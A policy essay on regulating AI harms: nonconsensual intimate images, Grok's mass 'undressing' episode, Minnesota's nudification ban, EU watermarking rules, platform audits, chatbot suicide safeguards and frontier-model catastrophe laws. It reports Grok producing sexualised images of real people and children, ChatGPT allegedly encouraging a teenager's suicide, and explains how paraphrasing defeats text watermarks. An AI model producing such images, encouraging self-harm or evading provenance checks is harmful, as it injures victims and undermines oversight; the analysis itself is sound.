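In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, Miers (2025) accepts that nonconsensual intimate images do serious harm, but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". Miers objects mainly to the act's requirement that platforms remove reported images. Someone could falsely report a lawful picture, such as consensual pornography or a news photograph of a naked protester, and a platform with 48 hours to decide might delete it.

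The financial incentives favour deletion. A platform that wrongly keeps an image risks a penalty of $53,088. If it wrongly deletes one in good faith, the act protects it from liability as long as the image appeared to be unlawful. If an ordinary post were worth $1 to the platform and the FTC penalised every wrongly kept image, the platform would save money by deleting any reported post with more than about a 0.002% chance of being unlawful. If the FTC penalised only one wrongly kept image in a thousand, that threshold would rise to about 2%.

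US copyright law has a similar removal system but gives more protection to the person who posted the material. That person can send a counter-notice to have it restored, and anyone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can be liable for damages. The Take It Down Act includes neither safeguard. Critics also fear political abuse, a worry President Trump encouraged in March 2025 when he told Congress he planned to use the bill for himself too.

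Some of these objections have good answers. A platform does not have to act on an invalid request, and the FTC can penalise it only for failing to "reasonably comply". A moderator can usually see whether a picture shows nudity or sex, so a politician would struggle to pass off an unflattering cartoon as an intimate image. Under election deepfake laws, by contrast, a moderator would have to judge whether a picture misleads voters. Mistakenly deleting a picture also usually does less harm than leaving a real victim's image online for another week, during which other people may copy it.

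These replies don't help much with lawful nudity, where a moderator can't tell from the picture whether the person consented. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and let the poster appeal afterwards. A penalty for knowingly false requests would also deter abuse without slowing genuine requests. So the objection supports amending the act much more strongly than repealing it.

Platforms may also use Section 230 to challenge the removal duty. A court has already relied on Section 230 to strike down California's law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes. Congress did not specify whether Section 230 or the removal duty takes priority, so a court may have to decide.

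### Grok and the problem of scale

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began publicly asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results as replies. Many of the images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and some showed children. Masnick (2026) recounts in *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* that Musk joined in by having Grok put his own head on a body in a bikini, and replied "perfect" to the result.

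The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. *The New York Times* separately estimated that at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women were posted over nine days.

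Neither figure is a count of crimes. The campaign group counted images of people in swimwear and did not examine the users' requests, so some of the images may have shown invented people or people who had consented. The federal act covers only nudity and sexual acts, which leaves out most of the bikini pictures, and its removal requirement had not yet taken effect. But even if only one image in a hundred was a fake nude of a real person, Grok would have made 30,000 of them in less than two weeks.

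Removing images one at a time cannot keep up with that rate of production. Suppose a tool makes 270,000 illegal images a day, roughly the campaign group's estimate for all sexualised images, and victims report every one immediately. If each request takes a moderator two minutes, the platform would need more than 1,100 moderators working eight-hour shifts. If each image stayed up for the full 48 hours the law allows, about 540,000 would be online at any time.

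In reality, victims would report only some of the images. They might never see the others, or might give up after the tenth request. If they reported half, another 135,000 images would stay online every day. Neither a shorter deadline nor more moderators would help with those, because the process starts only when a victim complains.

Criminal law has the same difficulty. Police have arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. Prosecutors could charge only a tiny fraction of the users in an episode this large, so users who know this have little reason to fear prosecution.

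Changing the tool can work much faster. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, and the following week it announced it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Testers still found ways round the restrictions, but X could reduce the supply within a few days by changing its own software, which removal requests could not have done.

### Who should be responsible, the user or the toolmaker?

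Musk responded that people who used Grok to make illegal content would "suffer consequences", and xAI has sued one of its users. People shown in the images have also sued xAI. In November 2026, several plaintiffs alleged that Grok was directly responsible for creating naked images from photographs taken of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

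The user chooses the victim and is clearly more to blame in a particular case. But there may be hundreds of thousands of users, most of whom are hard to find and many of whom can't pay damages. In Shavell's model, these are the two conditions under which lawsuits deter least. There are far fewer toolmakers, and a large one can pay damages and prevent many cases at once by refusing certain requests.

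Making toolmakers responsible can also affect everyone who uses the tools, including people who edit images lawfully, because a toolmaker can't see what each user intends. A law against publishing nonconsensual intimate images affects only the people who publish them.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota was the first state to try to stop the tools themselves, according to PetaPixel's *Minnesota Passes Landmark Bill to Ban AI Nudification Apps* (2026). Digital Policy Alert records that the governor signed the law on 7 May 2026 and that it took effect on 1 August. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72, H.F. No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from letting people use it to "nudify" an image, or from nudifying an image for a user. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service.

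HF 1606 defines nudifying as altering or generating an image of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person depicted. HF 1606 applies before anyone publishes the image, earlier than the federal act does.

The only exemption is for tools that require a user's technical skill, meaning substantial artistic or technological judgement. It seems intended to protect conventional photo-editing software. An expert can therefore still use such software to make a picture that a chatbot could not legally make on request. The distinction makes more sense as a way to limit the number of pictures than as a measure of the victim's injury, which is the same in both cases. Few people have the skill, and each picture takes them time.

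The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If 1,000 people each used a tool once, its owner could owe up to $500 million. The penalties fund services for crime victims. People shown in the images can also sue for up to three times their actual losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

### The overbreadth challenge

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that HF 1606 restricts speech because of its content and is overbroad, according to AI Challenge Watch. Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court can strike down a law that prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what it may legitimately prohibit, even if the person challenging it did something the state could have banned.

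Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, makes the case for overbreadth while condemning both Grok and nudification apps. He compares HF 1606 with Minnesota's earlier law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020:

| | Law upheld in 2020 | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Sharing a private sexual image | Letting someone use a tool to make a realistic nudified image |
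| Consent | Illegal only without consent | Makes no difference |
| State of mind | Must share it intentionally | None specified |
| Exemptions | Seven, including medicine, news and education | Tools that require technical skill |

In 2020 the court refused to treat such images as a new category of unprotected speech. It upheld the law because the requirements on consent and intent, along with the exemptions, kept it narrow. HF 1606 has almost none of those limits. Read literally, it could stop a tool from making a nude of a consenting artist's model, or a medical illustration from a patient's own photograph. Minnesota's definition of intimate parts, borrowed from its sexual assault law, includes the inner thigh, so the bill might also cover a picture that swaps someone's trousers for swimming shorts.

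An exception for consent would answer much of this criticism but make the law harder to follow. A chatbot cannot tell from a photograph whether the person in it consented, and a user who wants to humiliate a classmate will lie and say she did. Legislators may have left consent out for that reason. They could instead require toolmakers to verify it or to take reasonable precautions against abuse. Some of the uses lost to the ban would be worth little, but Minnesota will have trouble showing that a ban without an exception for consent is the narrowest way to protect people.

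Legislators nevertheless passed the ban almost unanimously, and the Minnesota branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, which often defends unpopular speech, backed the bill in February (ACLU of Minnesota, *HF 1606*, 2026).

### Why the judge let Minnesota enforce the law

On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary restraining order, a short emergency block on the law. xAI had requested the order nearly three months after the governor signed the law and only three days before the law took effect. He thought the delay suggested that any harm was not immediate.

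On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction. Judges usually consider whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how that harm compares with the harm to the other side, and what serves the public interest. Frank relied mainly on xAI's delay and a lack of irreparable harm. He found that the balance of harms and the public interest "steeply" favoured the state, but did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch.

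So the ruling doesn't establish that HF 1606 is constitutional. According to MPR News, Frank wrote that the harm from nudification is "undisputed" but that the constitutional issues "are complex". He left those issues for later in the case. The state's request to dismiss the lawsuit was still pending.

xAI appealed the same day. The appeal goes to the Eighth Circuit, which had already refused to block Minnesota's election deepfake law because Mary Franson waited 16 months to ask. xAI waited less than three, and courts often treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm, so it has a better argument than she did. A win on that point would still leave the Eighth Circuit or Frank to decide whether the law is overbroad.

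xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid penalties. Supporters of the law can reasonably call that a success, provided the features were the ones that undress people. If xAI also withdrew ordinary image editing, Minnesotans lost lawful tools because of an unclear law, which is the harm the overbreadth doctrine is supposed to prevent.

### Bans in the UK and the European Union

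Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Unlike the US act, this covers people who make an image and keep it to themselves. The government's Crime and Policing Bill also introduced a ban on making or supplying nudification tools. Ministers said the ban was aimed at tools designed for that purpose. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee, worried that this would leave out general-purpose tools such as Grok.

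A ban on single-purpose apps is easy to justify, because an app that only undresses people in images has few lawful uses. But such a ban would have done little about the largest known episode, which involved a chatbot that also writes code and answers questions.

EU negotiators took a different approach when they agreed on 7 May 2026 to amend the AI Act, as Tech Jack Solutions noted. The European Parliament announced that the deal would ban AI systems intended to create nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, as well as the sale of systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating such content. Companies would have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

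The EU's approach seems better suited to general-purpose tools than Minnesota's. A company that blocks nearly all abusive requests but misses a few could owe Minnesota $500,000 for each one it misses. It would probably have met a standard of reasonable safeguards. But regulators have to decide what is reasonable, and companies will argue for whatever they already do. It would help if a regulator sent each tool the same few thousand prohibited requests, using pictures of volunteers, and published how often each tool fulfilled them.

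### When a targeted attack becomes common

Although each faked nude is a targeted attack with its own victim, the newer rules resemble those for diffuse harm, because cheap tools have made the attacks too numerous to handle one by one. Toolmakers have duties that apply before anyone is harmed, much as factories have emissions limits, and regulators judge toolmakers partly by estimates and failure rates. Safeguards in a popular image tool are also a population strategy in Rose's sense, as are safeguards against catastrophic misuse.

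Regulating tools rather than images also raises a larger free-speech problem. The six state courts accepted narrow laws about particular images, but a rule for tools restricts uses that no victim has complained about, much as election deepfake laws restricted satire. A legislature therefore needs better evidence of scale to regulate tools than it needed for the original offence. The Grok estimates provide some of that evidence, but there is nothing comparable on trust in elections.

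Rules on AI tools will also miss some of the worst offenders. Strahler had more than 100 models to choose from, and anyone with a capable computer can run a downloaded model that no company supervises. Prosecution remains the main deterrent for such offenders. If the large chatbots refused casual requests, police would have fewer cases and could spend more time on determined abusers.

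## Labels, platform audits and chatbot duties

Laws against nudification tools rely on an identifiable victim and a picture that shows the harm. Other rules cover a whole product or information system, whether or not anyone can prove an injury, which makes them a natural choice for diffuse harm. But without identifiable victims, it is harder to know whether a rule has worked. Evaluators have to choose an outcome to measure, find a comparison that shows what would have happened without the rule, and check that companies have done more than produce paperwork.

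### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act deals with deception by requiring disclosure. It divides the work between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally. The duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, apply whether or not the content deceives or harms anyone:

| Who | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Tell people they are dealing with AI | When it is obvious |
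| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect it | Standard editing |
| Deployer who makes a deepfake | Disclose that it is artificial | Lighter duty for obvious satire, art or fiction |
| Deployer who publishes AI text on matters of public interest | Disclose that it is artificial | A person reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility |

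These duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The Commission also explains that someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media is not a deployer. An anonymous troll therefore doesn't have to label a fake video, although a political consultant does. The troll's file should still contain the provider's hidden mark, but viewers won't see it unless they or the platform check for it.

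A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission released it on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026) and reported that about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must do so some other way and may face more questions from regulators.

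Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code generally requires more than one layer of marking because no single technique is good enough. One layer is signed metadata, a record of origin attached to the file, which a screenshot removes. The other is an imperceptible watermark in the pixels, sound or choice of words.

### How a text watermark works

Anthropic began marking text from its Claude models on 2 August. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) describes the method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. At each step the model draws several candidates for the next word from those it would normally consider. A secret key and the preceding words determine which candidate wins a knockout contest. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can test whether the words match the key more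 often than they would by chance.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. As a simplified example, suppose each word has a 50% chance of fitting the key in ordinary text and a 60% chance in watermarked text. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 will fit, give or take 7. To keep false alarms to 1%, the detector should flag a passage only if at least 117 words fit. Watermarked passages average 120, so it will catch about 70% of them. With 400 words and the same false-alarm rate, it will catch about 95%.

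Changing a word spoils the test for that word and for the words just after it. If each test depends on a word and the four before it, changing a quarter of the words at random leaves only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the tests intact. The detector would then catch about 5% of the 200-word passages.

OpenAI's figures for its watermark follow a similar pattern. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with false alarms held to 1%, the company's detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of passages twice as long. Detection was substantially worse for mathematics, where the writer has fewer words to choose from. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

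### Who can check for a watermark?

A hidden mark is useful to readers only if they can check for it. OpenAI lets researchers and expert organisations apply to use its text detector, but keeps it off the public web because of the risk of errors. Anthropic also restricts access, but promises in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to widen it over time. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, was "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

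Publishing every detector would not entirely solve the problem. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, each with its own key. Even if all of them complied with the law, a reader would still have to check a suspicious post with a hundred services.

Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) describes a "detection dilemma" in which wider access to a detector also makes it easier to evade. A deceiver with access can keep editing a fake until the detector stops recognising it. The code nevertheless calls for free public detection of marked images, audio and video, and allows restricted access only for free-form text. This seems the wrong way round if the aim is to stop determined deceivers, since convincing fake video is more useful to them than fake prose. Restricting access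 to text detectors does little to stop evasion, because asking another model to rewrite a passage will probably remove the mark anyway. The better reason to restrict them is that people may trust them too much.

### Do labels punish honest users?

In Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026), Masnick argues that the feared wave of deepfakes never arrived and that marking will mostly burden people who use AI responsibly. A watermark reduces many kinds of help to a yes-or-no answer, which people hostile to AI can use to accuse others of cheating. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* adds that if people come to treat the detector as authoritative, users who know how to avoid it will escape suspicion even more easily. CREATe, a university blog, similarly predicts that text watermarking will flag some text it shouldn't and miss some it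 should catch.

Even a detector with a low error rate can lead to many false accusations. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 short essays, 50 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It will flag 40 AI essays and about 10 human-written ones, so about one accusation in five will be wrong. Even a correct result doesn't prove that AI wrote the essay. Anthropic's mark, for example, means only that Claude may have processed the text, and it appears on translations of people's own writing. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* lists translation among the uses that the EU does not require companies to mark.

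Supporters can reply that most people who pass on AI content never try to hide its origin. A mark that a skilled propagandist can remove may still help a platform identify millions of ordinary AI images, and the code encourages providers to build detection into platforms. Marks also help developers avoid training new models on the output of old ones. The complaint that watermarks make writing worse seems mistaken. Google DeepMind found no measurable loss of quality across roughly 20 million responses, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts reject the claim.

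These replies work better for images than for text. OpenAI already gives the public a web tool for checking its images and audio, and an image can keep its watermark when shared by people who aren't trying to remove it. A text mark is easier to lose, and an AI-written news article needs no visible label if a responsible editor has reviewed it. The critics are therefore largely right about text, but their case against marking images is weaker. Anyone can avoid both kinds of mark by running a downloaded model with marking switched off. Verfassungsblog recommends forensic tools, which look for signs of AI without needing a mark, but these are currently unreliable and the code makes them optional.

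Measuring compliance is fairly simple. Before the law applied, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined widely used image generators and found that only a minority marked their output adequately. Repeating that survey would show whether more companies now do so, but not whether the law has achieved its purpose of making Europeans better at recognising fakes.

OpenAI has decided to watermark ChatGPT text by default only in the EU, so people elsewhere could serve as a comparison group. Researchers could give both groups the yearly test suggested earlier, which mixes genuine and fake material, and see whether the EU group improves faster. They would need to check whether people reject unmarked genuine content or accept unmarked fakes, because readers may come to treat a missing label as proof that something is real.

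### How a platform audit works

Labels apply to individual pieces of content. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead makes very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, examine their whole service for "systemic risks". These include harm to elections, public debate, public health and children. The process repeats every year:

1. The platform assesses the risks from its design and from how people use it.
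2. It chooses measures to reduce them, such as changing how it recommends posts.
3. An outside auditor, whom the platform pays, checks whether it has met its obligations.
4. Approved researchers can request data to study the risks and the platform's response.

The European Commission supervises the process and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, Palumbo (2026) points out that platforms have considerable discretion. Nothing in the law indicates that they must reduce every risk they identify, and there is no agreed way to define or measure public debate and public security. The AI Act places similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

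This discretion is the DSA's main strength and its main weakness. Legislators don't have to predict which platform feature will cause trouble, as they do when writing a deepfake law, and nobody has to decide whether a particular post is false. But a platform can write a long report about risks to public debate, adopt a few measures it had already planned, and pass its audit without improving public debate.

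### What enforcement of the DSA has produced

The clearest early result concerned a product rather than speech. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission objected that TikTok had not first assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children, and it did not need to show that the app had harmed any child. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme and, that August, made a binding commitment not to bring it back to the EU.

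In July 2025 the European Commission made a preliminary finding against the online marketplace Temu, whose risk assessment had relied on general industry information instead of details about Temu itself. Test shoppers had found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, including unsafe baby toys. Test shopping is a good way to catch companies that file the required assessment without properly examining their own risks, because it measures those risks independently of the company's report. It worked here because a toy either meets safety standards or doesn't, but regulators can't use it to measure harms such as a loss of trust in elections.

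In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X. It fined X for a misleading verification badge, a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. All three made it harder for outsiders to know what was happening on the platform, but the Commission did not have to show that X had damaged public debate.

In January 2026 the Commission also opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU. A proper assessment before launch might have prevented many of the sexualised images that Grok later produced, since testers could have checked whether it would undress people in photographs. An audit duty can help prevent this kind of predictable abuse at an earlier stage than notice and removal.

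These cases show that the DSA can make platforms change their products and disclose information. They are much weaker evidence that it reduces diffuse harm. All the largest platforms in the EU have to comply, so there are no similar ones there to compare them with, and smaller platforms differ in too many other ways. The platforms could produce better evidence, because they routinely test changes on randomly chosen users. They could test a new recommendation system by measuring how often users with and without it see material that independent reviewers judge to be false. Researchers' access to data may therefore be more valuable than the audits, if platforms share the results of such experiments as well as lists of posts.

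### What chatbot laws require

Chatbots are a harder case than labels or platforms because the harm is concentrated in a few users. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and for almost all of them the conversations are harmless or useful, but a very small number become more delusional or suicidal while using one. Rose's prevention paradox fits this risk well because each user has a tiny chance of grave harm and companies can't reliably predict who will suffer it.

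California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have and publish a protocol to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users at risk to a crisis service.

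If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

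New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, also requires a crisis protocol. Its reminders that the chatbot is not human apply to adults as well as minors, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Disclosure is the easiest of these duties to check and probably the least useful for someone in crisis. A teenager can know that a chatbot is a machine and still depend on it. An operator that avoids learning its users' ages will know of fewer minors, which weakens the duties meant to protect them. The crisis protocol addresses the most serious harm most directly, but its value depends on what the chatbot does after it recommends a helpline.

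### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so even very low rates represented many people:

| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
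|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

The groups may overlap, so the numbers should not be added. The numbers are also sensitive to small errors. If the software wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, it would add 400,000 people to a row. The software will also miss people who hide what they are planning.

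The figures do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. Many people were suicidal before chatbots existed, and some suicidal people now tell a chatbot about it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that 3.7 million American adults, about 1.4%, made a suicide plan in 2023. If each was at risk for five or six weeks that year, about 0.15% would have been at risk in any one week, the same rate OpenAI found. The match is partly luck, since ChatGPT's users live all over the world and not everyone confides in it. But OpenAI's rate is roughly what one might see if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide.

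One might also see this if ChatGPT had large effects that cancelled out. Suppose that, of the 1.2 million people, conversations with ChatGPT persuaded 12,000 to seek help and pushed 1,200 closer to an attempt. The weekly count could look much the same as if the conversations had done neither. The 1,200 would still have suffered terrible harm, and helping ten times as many people would not excuse a fault the company could have fixed.

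A rising count would be just as hard to interpret. It might mean that chatbots were making people more distressed, that more people in distress were using them for support, or that the software had become better at detecting distress. The counts of crisis referrals that California will collect from 2027 have the same problem.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

An individual case can provide evidence that population figures cannot. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The company denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides can cite long records of what the chatbot told him, but a court still has to decide what he would have done without it.

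The case also exposes a weakness in SB 243's reporting requirement. More than 100 referrals to help would look impressive in an annual report, even if the chatbot was making his situation worse between referrals, as his parents say.

State attorneys general have since brought cases too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

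These suits partly solve the problem of victims who can't or don't sue, which Shavell's model represents with q. A state can act for all its residents, and a claim that a company misled the public about safety may succeed without proof that the product caused a particular death. In such a case, what OpenAI knew about the risks, and when, would matter a great deal. A company that measures distress among its users and publishes the results therefore gives plaintiffs evidence it could have avoided creating by not measuring. Requiring every large operator to publish comparable figures would remove the advantage of not measuring.

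### Testing whether chatbot safeguards work

Regulators can test a chatbot's behaviour without waiting for anyone to be hurt. Clinicians could write several hundred long conversations in which a simulated user gradually becomes suicidal, and score every major chatbot's replies. OpenAI already runs a similar test on its own set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, where an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the earlier version. An independent test would be more credible, and regulators should keep some of the conversations secret so that companies can't train their models to pass.

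A chatbot that replies well in tests may still not save lives, and measuring its effect on deaths would require an enormous study. About 14 Americans in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Detecting a 10% fall in that rate would take about 11 million people in each group for a year, by the formula used earlier for surveys of trust. Few medical trials could recruit that many, but a large chatbot company could introduce a new safeguard to randomly chosen users a few months before everyone else, without removing anyone's existing protections.

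To find out whether a safeguard reduces suicide, researchers would have to link the company's records of who used it with health agencies' death records, because neither side has both. That would require strong privacy protection and probably a law. Researchers could start by measuring emergency treatment for self-harm, which is much more common than suicide, so the study could be smaller.

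## Frontier model laws and their catastrophe thresholds

Frontier model laws deal with rarer and much larger harms than chatbot laws do, such as an epidemic that someone starts with an AI model's help. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted such laws since 2024. Each law covers only a few developers and gives them duties that apply before anyone is hurt.

The three state laws define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. This definition matters more than any other clause because most of what developers must assess, publish and report concerns catastrophic risk.

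### Which developers the laws cover

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Engineers usually estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough for the model to qualify.

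Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". The heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, use the same two thresholds.

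Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to write safety reports, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a frontier model and sell very little. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report safety incidents. But the main civil penalties in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers, so the start-up could ignore those duties at fairly low financial risk.

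The EU's AI Act has no revenue trigger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have the duties for systemic-risk models, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

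### What counts as a catastrophe

Under the state laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
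- carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The laws exclude lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. They also do not count a fall in share prices as property damage.

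The clause on cyberattacks covers attacks that a model carries out alone, but probably not those that a human directs. If a criminal used a model to break into a hospital's network and approved every step himself, the attack would probably fall outside the definition even if 60 patients died. So the state laws exclude diffuse harm and probably also a plausible kind of deliberate mass killing.

The thresholds are partly arbitrary. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) made this criticism of AI companies' own safety policies. The first version of Anthropic's policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without a rigorous justification for either number. Kasirzadeh warned that a company could argue for whichever threshold let it escape scrutiny.

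The states' thresholds are far lower, and their casualty and dollar figures are roughly consistent. One billion dollars is $20 million for each of 50 deaths, and the US Department of Transportation has valued a prevented death at about $13 million. But the laws count a serious injury the same as a death, and it's hard to see why a 51st victim should turn an incident into a catastrophe. Any fixed number has this problem, which is tolerable if companies know the number in advance.

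| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue | Over $500 million for full duties | Same | Same | No minimum |
| Deaths or damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Same | Same | No fixed number |
| Listed risks | Weapons of mass destruction, autonomous crime, loss of control | Same | Same | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
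| Safety framework | Published | Published | Published from 2028 | Sent to regulator; summary published where necessary |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
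| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

### What developers must do

A large frontier developer in California must publish a safety framework that covers how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment. About every three months, it must also send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

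The company chooses its own tests and safeguards, but the state can penalise it for not following the framework it has published. This gives companies an incentive to promise vague tests, because it is easier to catch a company breaking a strict, specific promise. New York tries to limit this by requiring companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register, which means filing a statement that names their owners and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Registration is much weaker than a licence, since neither state judges whether a model is safe before release.

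ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the California attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it covers only employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another department who notices a danger must rely on older whistleblower law.

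Illinois has the best answer to this objection so far. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will check each year whether the developer has met the act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

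Illinois's audits check compliance with a company's own framework and don't test the model, so a company with a weak framework could still get a clean report. The EU's Code expects qualified outsiders to test the model itself, unless the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe, or the developer has tried and failed to find suitable evaluators. The audits and tests would work well together, because the tests would show what the model can do and the audits would show whether the company acted on the results.

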